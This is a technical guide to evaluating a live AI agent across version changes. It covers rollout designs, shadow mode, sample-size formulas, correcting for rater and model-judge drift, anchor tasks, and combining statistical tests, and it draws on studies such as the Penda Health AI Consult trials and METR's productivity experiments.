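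Another update taught the same model to file science and technology news under business. It worked for 83% of the articles, but about 90% of the changed decisions were unrelated to classifying news, and accuracy on other tasks fell by 10.5 points. The training examples had always listed the answers in the same order, so the model had learned to favour the letter C. When updates were trained to preserve the old model's answers on unlabelled prompts, leakage fell to roughly 1% to 5%.

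Showing that leakage is below a 2% limit takes at least 172 tasks outside the declared region if the update has no leakage, and about 1,070 if its leakage is 1%. These figures apply to a test designed for repeated checking. When a simulated tester instead recalculated an ordinary confidence bound every five tasks, it wrongly passed 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit.

Leakage includes improvements as well as damage, and a low figure does not mean that the intended change was good. The method also needs clear-cut decisions, such as approve, refuse or pass to a human. In open-ended chat, processing prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's answers, and no update could pass. The experiments used retrained models, so leakage from prompt edits has yet to be measured.

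### Four ways to change over

A version that passes its acceptance test can enter the run in several ways. Shadow mode usually comes before one of the other three.

| Method | How it works | What the team can compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch | All new tasks go to the new version from a set time | Results before and after | Users, tasks and raters may change too |
| Overlap period | Each new task goes to the old or new version at random | Both versions over the same period | Some users stay on the worse version |
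| Staggered rollout | A random share of tasks goes to the new version, and the share grows in steps | Both versions within each step | Few results in the early steps |
| Shadow mode | The new version receives copies of live tasks, but nothing it does takes effect | Both versions on the same tasks | The new version never experiences the results of its actions |

An abrupt switch is sometimes unavoidable, for example when a provider withdraws the old model or the agent needs a safety patch. Evaluators then have to estimate the upgrade's effect with the weaker methods for versions that never overlap, which a later section covers.

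An overlap period is the best way to measure an upgrade, provided that users or requests are assigned to versions at random. If the new version goes first to volunteers or to the easiest requests, the comparison is no better than a before-and-after one.

A staggered rollout limits the damage a bad version can do. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes sending 5% to 10% of traffic to a new prompt, watching it for 24 to 48 hours, and reversing the change if results decline. At 1,000 requests a month, the refund agent's new version would receive three to seven requests in two days, enough to notice a crash but not a drop in quality. At 10,000 requests a day, it would receive 1,000 to 2,000 in the same period, which would provide much more evidence.

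Pooling results across the steps of a rollout can make two equally good versions look different. Suppose both versions succeed on 80% of tasks in the first week and 60% in the second, when tasks are harder. Each week has 1,000 tasks, and the new version gets 10% of them in the first week and 50% in the second. Its overall success rate is 380 out of 600, or 63.3%, while the old version's is 1,020 out of 1,400, or 72.9%. The new version looks 9.5 points worse only because a larger share of its tasks came from the harder week. Comparing the versions within each week avoids this error.

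### What shadow mode can and cannot test

Shadow mode is a sensible step before live use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places it after offline and simulated tests and before a limited release, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk uses. It can reveal faults that isolated tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a case study of embodied agents, it revealed an average of 17 more cases of drift from policy and 8 more of unstable retrying per repetition of the experiment.

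The weakness of shadow testing is that an agent's actions change what happens next. Suppose a customer asks for a refund. The live version pays at once, while the shadow version would have asked for the order number. The customer never sees that question and replies "thanks", so the shadow version has to continue a conversation it would not have been in. If it then checks the payment system, it finds a refund it did not make. After the first difference, the shadow version's record no longer shows how it would have performed.

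Simulating the customer and the payment system would let the shadow version continue, but the result would then depend on the simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes agentic work with many tools as especially challenging because the tester has to simulate the external systems too. Shadow mode is therefore most useful for tasks with a single decision, for the agent's first action, or for tools that only give advice.

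### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 75% to 80%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each task goes to only one version, the number needed per version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20] / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% error rate and the 80% power. The company needs about 2,180 requests in total, which would take the refund agent more than two months. A two-week overlap with 250 requests per version could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

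If both versions can attempt the same tasks, differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. What matters then is *d*, the share of tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails. If *d* is 15%:

*n* = (1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − 0.05²))² / 0.05² ≈ 470

The saving depends on how often the two versions disagree. At 30% disagreement, the team would need about 940 tasks. Two agents with these success rates would disagree on 35% of tasks if their failures were unrelated, and pairing would then save almost nothing. The team should estimate *d* in a small trial before relying on the lower figure.

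Pairing works for stored requests with copied tools, but not for live refunds, because only one version can pay each refund. A small team could therefore use paired stored tasks to estimate the gain and a shorter overlap to check for serious problems with real customers.

### Tasks in progress and inherited memory

If a task starts on one version and finishes on another, its result can't be attributed to either. The simplest rule is to let the old version finish the tasks it has started and send only new tasks to the new one. The old version then has to keep running after the switch, and the team has to wait for its last outcomes. For the refund agent, that wait includes the 14 days in which a customer can reopen a request.

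Sometimes the old version must be stopped before its open tasks are finished, for example because it is harming customers. The team should then mark every transferred task and apply the rule given in the protocol, such as counting the handover as a failure. Dropping those tasks would favour the old version if difficult requests take longest and so are most likely to be open at the switch. While both versions are running, a returning customer should get the same version as before, or one version's mistakes could affect the other's score.

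A new version that starts with an empty memory is at a disadvantage against an agent with weeks of notes. If both versions write to the same memory, each can use the other's notes. For a fair comparison, the team can give each version a copy of the same saved memory and keep the copies separate. This may still favour the old version, because the notes suit its habits. An evaluation of the maintained service should instead use whatever memory the new version would have when serving customers, because any notes it inherits are part of the upgrade.

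The team should keep the saved copy in case it has to bring back the old version. Lonkar points out that restoring a configuration does not undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. If the agent paid the wrong customer, someone still has to recover the money separately.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a decision-support tool called AI Consult that changed while researchers were studying it. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. It is not an agent, and the clinician makes every decision. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

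In January 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits over the following 11 weeks. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The first month, to 28 February, was an induction period in which the tool kept changing. Penda rewrote prompts and adjusted alert thresholds so that AI Consult would not ask for tests the clinics lacked. Staff who watched clinicians also found that responses arrived too late to be useful because so many requests were running at once. Penda re-engineered the software and brought the average response time below three seconds. The main analysis used only visits from 1 March to 18 April, and the researchers reported the induction month separately. Independent physicians, who did not know which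 clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of visits for errors.

| Type of error | Reduction in induction month | Reduction in main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Random assignment continued throughout, so each column compares clinicians who worked during the same weeks. Pooling the columns would have mixed results from the unfinished tool with results from the finished one.

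The researchers treat the larger reductions after February as evidence for "active deployment", the coaching and feedback that Penda introduced in March. The data cannot separate the effect of active deployment from the effects of the faster software, the better prompts or the clinicians' growing experience. Judging by the published intervals, the difference between the periods is also only just significant at the usual 5% level for history-taking, and not significant for diagnosis or treatment.

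Penda ran AI Consult in shadow mode for some clinicians, logging its alerts without showing them. Throughout the study, 45% to 50% of these clinicians' visits began with a red signal. Among clinicians who could see the alerts, the rate fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because they learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered them. Shadow mode alone would have missed this effect because clinicians can't learn from alerts they don't see.

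A formal trial with fewer patients followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. They specified the configuration much as an agent evaluator should, listing the model (GPT-4o, "May 2025 release"), the temperature (0.1) and the output limit (1,024 tokens). They also version-controlled the prompt and published it.

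A model released in May cannot have handled patients who enrolled in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the description of the model is imprecise. Logging the exact snapshot name with each visit would settle the question.

A temporary error in the medical-records system also gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult, causing 45 protocol violations, or 0.4% of recruited visits. Staff quickly found and corrected it. The error affected so few visits that it could have diluted the tool's effect only slightly, and an analysis restricted to visits that followed the protocol gave the same result. A faulty routing rule could cause the same problem in an agent evaluation, so the team should check which version handled each task instead of relying on the planned assignment.

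The trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The direction probably reversed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The largest clinic, Zimmerman, had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. This is the same problem as the refund agent's changing task mix. It arose despite randomisation because the trial randomised about 100 clinicians rather than thousands of patients. The planners had increased the sample by half to allow for similarities among each clinician's patients. A team that assigns whole customers or offices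 to agent versions needs a similar allowance, and it can avoid much of the imbalance by randomising separately within each office, as Penda's first study did within each clinic.

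## Keeping scores comparable when raters, tasks and users change

A change of raters, tasks or users can move the score of an unchanged agent, so a live evaluation needs checks on all three as well as on new versions. Suppose two people grade the refund agent's conversations, and the first would pass 75% of the same conversations of which the second would pass 65%. If the first grades all of October's sample and each grades half of November's, the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

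### How a change of rater looks like a change in the agent

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, write each score as a sum:

Score = state of the agent + severity of the rater + noise

Severity is how far a rater's scores typically lie above or below a reference rater's, so a strict rater has a negative value. Noise covers chance and the difficulty of the particular task. Comparing the average scores of two periods then gives:

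Change in average score = change in the agent + sum over raters of (change in share of grading × severity) + noise

The refund agent's second rater has a severity of −10 points and went from doing none of the grading to doing half of it. This lowers the average score by 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, which looks like a decline in the agent's performance.

### The interviewing agent

Zhang and Esposito studied Zara, an agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, three people scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about two weeks apart. They used nine checklists for issues such as response delay, interruptions and frozen video, and the researchers averaged the checklist scores into an overall score. Rater A worked on every batch and was the only rater until 21 May, when Rater B joined and began scoring about half of each batch.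 Rater C scored only 47 recordings.

On the same batches, B's overall scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations per month over the five months, so a company that looked only at that figure would have concluded that its engineering work had achieved nothing. After adjusting for the raters, the trend was 0.102 per month, and in A's scores alone it was 0.124. From 9 May to 10 August, for example, the adjusted score rose by 0.48. Over the same period, B's share of the grading went from zero to 43%, which lowered the raw average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 (the figures are rounded).

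The adjustment works because A and B graded interviews from the same weeks. If nobody deliberately gave one rater the harder interviews, the gap between their average scores must come from the raters. B was stricter in all nine batches they shared, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, which is more variation than chance would explain. One correction is therefore adequate for tracking a trend over months, but too imprecise for judging a single batch.

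B was stricter than A on only some measures. B marked response delay 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, agreed with A about frozen video, and flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often. The two differed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. An evaluator who corrects only the overall score could send engineers to fix the wrong part of the agent, so each checklist needs its own correction.

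The change log recorded three deployments of new code. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches before each deployment with the two after it. They did the same for 23 April, when the model vendor launched a new version to the public while micro1 kept requesting the old one by name. That launch should have had no effect on Zara, so the date serves as a placebo.

| Date | Event | Change in overall score (standard deviations) | Change in critical failures (percentage points) |
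|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Deployment: new voice model, large prompt rewrite | +0.20 | +4.7 |
| 23 April | Vendor launch (placebo) | +0.02 | +4.0 |
| 16 July | Deployment: next voice model, shorter prompts | 0.00 | −0.8 |
| 29 July | Deployment: reconnection limit, question tracker | +0.12 | −0.7 |

The near-zero placebo result for the overall score offers weak reassurance. One of its two "before" batches dates from 5 April, before the first deployment, so a lasting rise of 0.20 on 12 April would by itself have produced a placebo result of about 0.10. Including that batch also makes the placebo's critical-failure figure impossible to interpret. Four batches are also too few for a reliable test. The April rise has a p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no effect) of 0.008 if every recording is treated as independent, and 0.29 if recordings are grouped by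 batch.

The largest jump in the adjusted score, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the latest deployment. Nothing in the change log explains it. Someone may have changed a setting stored outside the code repository, the vendor may have made an unannounced update, or different candidates may have applied.

Zhang and Esposito could not rule out the last of these, because the recordings had no information about the job or the candidate. The company's records show that software jobs rose from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April but only 44% for those posted in August.

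Support tickets give some outside confirmation of the improvement. From May to September, the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month. The number of interview tickets did not fall, but technical tickets grew faster, and the number of interviews roughly doubled. Neither the tickets nor the scores show that evaluating Zara made it better, because micro1 had no unevaluated part of the service to compare.

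### How long a reading stays informative

The unexplained movement matters because a company may go on relying on an old result. Zhang and Esposito treated the agent's state as wandering at random, with its variance growing by *q* each week. They estimated *q* only from periods without a logged deployment. If *P* is the variance of the latest estimate, then after *s* weeks:

Variance of the forecast = *P* + *q* × *s*

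They counted a reading as out of date once the forecast's standard deviation reached *D*, the size of a change the company would want to notice:

*s* = (*D*² − *P*) / *q*

The unexplained movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 per week, so *q* is about 0.0074. For *D* they used 0.20, the rise after the April deployment. Their published forecasts imply a *P* of about 0.003, which gives (0.040 − 0.003) / 0.0074, or five weeks. Across the 95% interval for the weekly movement, the answer ranges from 1 to 21 weeks.

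The estimate depends heavily on the jump in late May. When Zhang and Esposito excluded that jump too, the estimated drift fell to zero, though with an upper limit well above the original figure. Zara's overall score seems to have moved in a few steps instead of drifting steadily, so five weeks is not a fixed point at which a sample goes out of date. The figure still suggests that an eight-week run needs grading throughout, because a sample from the first two weeks could be out of date before the run ends.

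In the same model, when sampling noise is small, the best interval between grading batches is √(2*c* / (*kq*)), where *c* is the cost of a batch and *k* is the weekly cost of each unit of uncertainty about the agent. Quadrupling the variance *q* therefore halves the interval. Zhang and Esposito did not know either cost, so they did not calculate an interval for micro1.

### Working with human raters

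At least one rater should grade part of every batch throughout the run, and a new rater should share batches with that person before taking over. If one rater replaces another overnight, no calculation can separate the new rater's effect on the scores from the effects of whatever else happened that week.

Having two raters grade the same conversations gives the most direct comparison, but it takes more conversations than a team might expect. If both raters grade 100 conversations and disagree on 20, the 95% interval for the difference between their pass rates is about ±9 points. Halving the interval takes 400 conversations. The added expense is still modest compared with the harm of misreading a run. Micro1 paid its raters an average of $7,806 a month, so grading one recording in ten twice would have added roughly $780 a month.

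A single rater's standards can also shift. If A had become more lenient over the five months, A's scores would have shown a false improvement. The remedy is to mix a few unmarked transcripts from a fixed, older set into each new batch. Because these transcripts don't change, a lasting shift in their scores comes from the rater.

For pass-or-fail grades, subtracting a fixed number of points is only a rough correction, since a strict rater has less room to disagree when nearly all the work is good. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. With only two grades, it reduces to:

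Log-odds of a pass = quality of the work − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion

In this version, a strict rater has a positive severity. If one rater's severity is 0.5 higher than another's, the stricter rater passes about 85% of work at a quality level where the other passes 90%, and 38% where the other passes 50%.

The grading form should also ask for an overall impression. On a pre-release version of Zara, the average impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of ten while the checklist scores barely changed, because the rater disliked something the checklists didn't cover.

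### When the rater is a model

A new version of a model rater is a new rater, even if the grading prompt stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions that scored essays. Severity differed between the versions in all five pairs, and the direction of the change varied even within one model family, so a team cannot assume that newer models grade more strictly.

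Comparing averages can miss worse problems than a shift in severity. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals, and found a different kind of change in each model.

| Change in the scores | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Most scores shift in the same direction | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.33 standard deviations | Correct the scores, using a fixed set of examples |
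| The ranking changes | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rescore the old work, or keep the old rater |
| Good and bad work get the same score | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals one value | Do not use the new rater |

The new Mistral model still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone who read its explanations would have noticed nothing wrong.

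Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 test calls on a small fixed set to diagnose the problem before the new rater scores anything important. They chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried them unchanged on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On 48 fixed proposals, GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, and the two versions put 12.5% of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. This test identified the kind of change but understated its size, since on a larger set the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the disagreement 33%. A correction fitted to the small set reduced that disagreement only to 19%.

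Rescoring the whole run with the new rater is therefore the safer default. Even the switch to Qwen 3.6, which shifted scores fairly uniformly, reordered the proposals more than scoring them twice with either Qwen version did. A team that has stored its transcripts can rescore them even if the provider has withdrawn the old rater. The protocol should state in advance which rater's scores will count.

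Rescoring at a planned upgrade will not catch a silent update to the rater. To detect one, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, mixes human-graded examples into the items the model rater scores and tracks the gap between its scores and the human grades. The agent and its users cannot affect that gap, so a shift points to the rater. Li tested this by switching the rater from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 human-graded examples, and one rescored for every five live items, the method caught the switch in all 60 simulated runs on chat responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 examples, and one rescored for every 20 live items, it caught the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each.

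With too few examples, the method can also mistake a change in the rater for a change in the product. When Li made the rater much harsher, the change showed up so slowly in the smaller set that the method attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chat responses. In a test with a stricter grading prompt and the larger set, waiting for 300 items instead of 50 before reaching a verdict reduced such errors from 29 in 120 runs to 10. The method's main drawback is that it is slow. It took a median of 498 items to detect the lenient rater on chat responses, about two weeks of the refund agent's traffic.

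### Anchor tasks and how they wear out

Old transcripts test the rater. To separate changes in the agent from changes in its users and their requests, the team also needs anchor tasks, which can be the same fixed tasks that it repeats to detect unannounced changes. The three scores together show where a change came from:

| What changed | Old transcripts, graded again | Anchor tasks, attempted again | Live score |
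|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | Moves | Moves | Moves |
| Agent | Steady | Moves | Moves |
| Users or task mix | Steady | Steady | Moves |

If a new rater and a new agent version arrive in the same week, the score change on the old transcripts estimates the rater's effect. The rest of the change on the anchor tasks is due to the agent. Any remaining change in the live score comes from users and tasks, and a later section covers adjusting for the task mix.

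Anchor tasks become less useful as the agent improves, because an agent that passes all of them cannot show further gains. In the interviewing study, the median checklist already had full marks in more than 90% of recordings. General tests for AI models have a similar problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation METR, describes capabilities that are getting harder to measure as they grow.

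The right answers can change too. If the company extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, an old anchor task may penalise the agent for following the new policy. Live requests may also drift away from the anchors until a steady anchor score is weak evidence of how well the agent serves current customers. Artificial examples may also exaggerate differences between raters. Gemma 4 looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on proposals that included examples built to be clearly sound or clearly flawed. On ordinary proposals, the difference was 0.11 and could have been chance.

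Leaks are harder to spot. The agent may store an anchor task in its memory, developers may tune prompts to the set, or the tasks may enter a later model's training data. In Zhang and Yang's tests, Qwen 3.6 correctly recognised 29% of the proposals and Qwen 3.5 recognised 12%. The same set was therefore less novel to the newer version, although recognition does not prove that a proposal was in the training data.

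Clearing the agent's memory after each anchor task prevents the first kind of leak. To detect the other kinds, the team can hold back part of the anchor set and use it only every month or two. If scores rise on the everyday anchors but not on the held-back ones, the everyday anchors have probably leaked.

When anchor tasks need replacing, the same version should attempt the old and new ones in the same week. Suppose it passes 80% of 200 old tasks and 70% of 200 new ones. The new set is about 10 points harder, with a 95% interval of roughly ±8 points. Every complete replacement adds an error of that size to comparisons with the start of the run. Replacing a fifth of the tasks at a time is better, because the other 160 can still be compared directly.

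### When better tools change who takes part

Anchor tasks cannot show what is missing when people stop bringing some of their work to the evaluation. METR ran into this problem while studying whether AI tools speed up experienced open-source programmers. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR assigned each task at random to be done with or without AI. After a first experiment in early 2025, METR began another that August with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report the results:

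| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

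Better tools were one cause, but METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. The time records had also become unreliable because developers worked on other things while their agents ran.

Recording which tool version each developer used, and analysing the versions separately, would not have fixed the experiment. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks of equal length. The old tools save 10% of the time on ten of them and 30% on the other ten, an average of 20%. The new tools save 10% on the first ten and 60% on the second ten, an average of 35%, but the developer now holds back eight of the second ten from the experiment for fear of having to do them by hand. The measured saving is then (10 × 10% + 2 × 60%) / 12, or about 18%, which is lower than the 20% for the old tools even though the new tools save much more time.

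Analyzing the versions separately still gives 20% and 18%. Random assignment makes each figure unbiased for the tasks developers submitted, but the data don't cover the tasks they withheld. Giving more weight to submitted tasks that resemble the withheld ones would help only if both had the same savings, and developers withheld tasks because they expected larger savings from them.

METR therefore considered other designs. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would reduce developers' selection of tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same task removes that selection altogether. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5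 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, but the result covers only one task.

A fixed task also misses the new work people take on once their tools improve. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates the gains on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work, and shows that the three can differ substantially.

A live agent can lose tasks in a similar way. Customers who distrust a new version may immediately ask for a person, and staff may send difficult requests elsewhere. The team should list every eligible request as it arrives, before anyone knows which version will handle it, and track the share that never reaches the agent. If that share rises from 5% to 20% after an upgrade, a higher success rate may only mean that the agent no longer receives the hardest requests.

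## Combining results from several versions

At the end of a run, each version may have handled too few tasks to give a useful result. Combining their results gives a larger sample, but every method of doing this assumes something about how the versions, or the periods in which they ran, resemble each other.

Evaluators can calculate what it costs not to combine. Kunz, Jörgens and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical trials impacted by the COVID-19 pandemic*, work out how much power remains if researchers analyse only a share τ of the planned sample. For a trial planned with 80% power and a one-sided test at the 2.5% level (a test that looks only for an improvement), the formula is:

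Remaining power = Φ(0.84 × √τ − 1.96 × (1 − √τ))

If the agent changes after four-fifths of the planned tasks, analysing only the first version's tasks reduces statistical power from 80% to 71%. If it changes halfway, power falls to 51%. A team that would lose only the last fifth of its tasks may therefore do better to report the first version alone than to combine results across versions and have to justify doing so.

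### Separate estimates on one task mix

Standardisation makes the fewest assumptions, because it keeps the versions apart and only puts their scores on the same task mix. The evaluator chooses a mix, then weights each version's success rates by it:

Standardised rate = sum over task types of (share in the chosen mix × success rate on that type)

In the example where version 2 was better on both easy and hard tasks but had a lower overall score, equal weights give 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70.0% for version 1 and 0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 55% = 74.0% for version 2. Version 2 leads by 4.0 points. The standard error of that lead is:

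√(sum over task types of share² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' success rates on a task type, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks. The result is 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 7.7. Other mixes give different answers from the same data:

| Mix (easy / hard) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October's (60 / 40) | 74.0% | 77.8% | 3.8 | 0.3 to 7.3 |
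| Equal (50 / 50) | 70.0% | 74.0% | 4.0 | 0.3 to 7.7 |
| November's (20 / 80) | 58.0% | 62.6% | 4.6 | −0.3 to 9.5 |

November's mix gives the largest lead, but its interval is the only one that includes zero, because the mix puts most of the weight on hard tasks and version 1 handled only 400 of those. A team that chose the mix after seeing this table could pick whichever one gave the verdict it wanted on the upgrade, so the protocol should specify the mix in advance.

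Standardisation works badly when a version has handled few tasks of some type. If version 1 had attempted only 20 hard tasks, its 50% success rate on them would have a margin of error of about ±22 points, which would add ±11 points of uncertainty to the equally weighted score. If it had attempted none, its equally weighted score could not be calculated from its results. Finer categories make small or missing samples more likely, but coarse ones can hide a shift within a category, such as the hard tasks in November being harder than those in October.

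The lead may also be due to the passage of time. If customers had learned by November to include their order numbers, any agent might have scored four points higher on both kinds of task. Kunz and colleagues suggest standardising a disrupted trial's results to the patients who joined before the pandemic, but this method has the same limitation.

### Combination tests

If each version had its own concurrent comparison, the evaluator can test each version separately and combine the results instead of pooling the tasks. Suppose requests were randomly assigned to the refund agent or the human refund desk throughout the run. Comparing version 1 with the desk in October gives one test, and comparing version 2 with the desk in November gives another. November's harder requests do not bias the second test, because the desk received them too.

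Bauer and Köhne published a simple rule for this in 1994. It tells researchers to multiply the two one-sided p-values and declare an effect at the 2.5% level if the product is below 0.0038. The inverse normal method uses z-scores, where a z-score is an estimated difference divided by its standard error:

Combined z = √w × z₁ + √(1 − w) × z₂

The squared weights, w and 1 − w, are usually the planned shares of the sample. Suppose the team fixed them at 0.6 and 0.4 before the run, and the z-scores are 1.5 and 1.6. The combined z is then 0.775 × 1.5 + 0.632 × 1.6 = 2.17. The one-sided p-value is about 0.015, which is significant at the 2.5% level even though the separate p-values, 0.067 and 0.055, are not. The result is also significant under Bauer and Köhne's rule, because the product of the two p-values, 0.0037, is just under the cutoff.

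The team has to keep these weights even if version 2 handles more tasks than planned. If the team could choose the weights that gave the highest combined z, the chance of a false positive would rise from 2.5% to about 6.2%.

A significant combined result shows only that at least one version beats the desk, and that could be the version the company has already retired. The result can be significant even if the other version did slightly worse than the desk. With the same weights as before, z-scores of 3.5 for version 1 and −0.5 for version 2 combine to 2.39.

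Lösch and Neuhäuser (2008), in *The statistical analysis of a clinical trial*, describe a further step that can identify which version had an effect. Once the combined test is significant, researchers may also claim an effect for any single phase whose own p-value is within the same limit. In the refund example, the p-values of 0.067 and 0.055 are both above the limit of 0.025, so the company could not use the result to justify keeping version 2.

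Combination tests are so flexible that they can control error rates and still produce a meaningless positive result. In the talk *Considerations behind the Reflection Paper on Confirmatory Trials with an Adaptive Design*, Koch, a statistician at Germany's drug regulator, imagines a drug trial that starts by measuring relief from angina and then switches to sexual function. The p-values are 0.064 and 0.056, and their product of 0.0036 passes Bauer and Köhne's rule. The trial counts as a success even though it hasn't shown convincingly that the drug helps with either condition. An agent team would make the same mistake if it combined a test of correct refunds in October with a test of customer satisfaction in November.

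### Trials that changed who could join

Trial statisticians have studied a related problem, in which the treatment stays the same but an amendment changes which patients may join. *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials* reports that three to five amendments per trial are not uncommon, and calls the result a "moving" target population. In one asthma trial, researchers raised the upper limit on patients' lung function twice because recruitment was slow, from 2.0 litres to 2.5 and then to 3.0.

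Chow and Shao, who presented that example, proposed fitting a line through the averages for each phase. Suppose a team evaluating an agent twice widens the range of requests it counts, so that disputed bills make up 20%, then 40%, then 70% of the tasks. The same version of the agent succeeds on 78%, 72% and 63% of them. The success rate falls by 0.3 points for each additional percentage point of disputed bills, so the line predicts a 69% success rate when disputed bills make up half the tasks.

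The prediction assumes that the trend is linear and that nothing else changed. If the agent had also been upgraded at each amendment, the line would mix the effect of the upgrades with that of the requests. Lösch and Neuhäuser also point out that after a single amendment, each group has only two points. The line passes through both, so the estimate for the original population is just the result from before the amendment.

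They recommend testing each phase separately and combining the p-values with Fisher's method, on which Bauer and Köhne's rule is based. In their simulations, an amendment came after a third or half of the patients had joined, and outcomes then became more variable. Separate tests had up to 7.1 percentage points more power than pooling all the patients, but pooling had up to 3.4 points more when the phases were similar. Separate tests became more powerful than pooling when the inflation factor for variability reached about 1.4 to 1.6.

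Agent evaluations with pass-or-fail outcomes will rarely reach that point. When the refund agent's success rate fell from 74.0% to 62.6%, the variance of its outcomes rose by only about 22%. Simpson's paradox is the better reason to test versions separately, and Lösch and Neuhäuser also mention it as a danger of pooling counts.

The method assumes that nobody used unblinded results to decide on the amendment. This condition is hard to meet for agents because the team chooses when to switch versions. If it upgrades as soon as version 1 has a good week against the desk, version 1's p-value will be too low, and the error will carry over into the combined test.

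### Redesigning a run that is under way

The FDA's draft guideline on adaptive designs says that controlling the Type I error rate requires researchers to specify in advance how they will combine evidence across stages. But a provider may withdraw a model halfway through a run whose protocol has no such rule. In that case, researchers can continue by using the method in Müller and Schäfer's *A general statistical principle for changing a design any time* (2004), which lets them change the remaining sample size, the test, the outcome measure or the schedule of interim looks without raising the Type I error rate.

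They first calculate the conditional rejection probability. This is the chance that the original design would go on to declare an effect, given the results so far, if there were really none. For a simple design with one final test, it follows from a formula in Kunzmann, Grayling and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Power and Friends*:

Conditional rejection probability = 1 − Φ((c − √τ × z) / √(1 − τ))

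Here c is the threshold for the final test, z is the current z-score and τ is the share of the planned data already collected. Suppose the refund agent's run has a threshold of 1.96, for a one-sided test at the 0.025 level, and has z = 1.5 halfway through. Then (1.96 − 0.707 × 1.5) / 0.707 = 1.27, which gives a probability of about 0.10. The team can redesign the rest of the run however it likes, as long as it tests the new data alone at the 0.10 level.

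| z-score halfway | Level for testing the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1.0 | 3.8% |
| 1.5 | 10% |
| 2.5 | 39% |

If there is no effect, these levels average 2.5% across all possible halfway results, weighted by their probability. The redesigned run therefore has the same overall error rate as the original.

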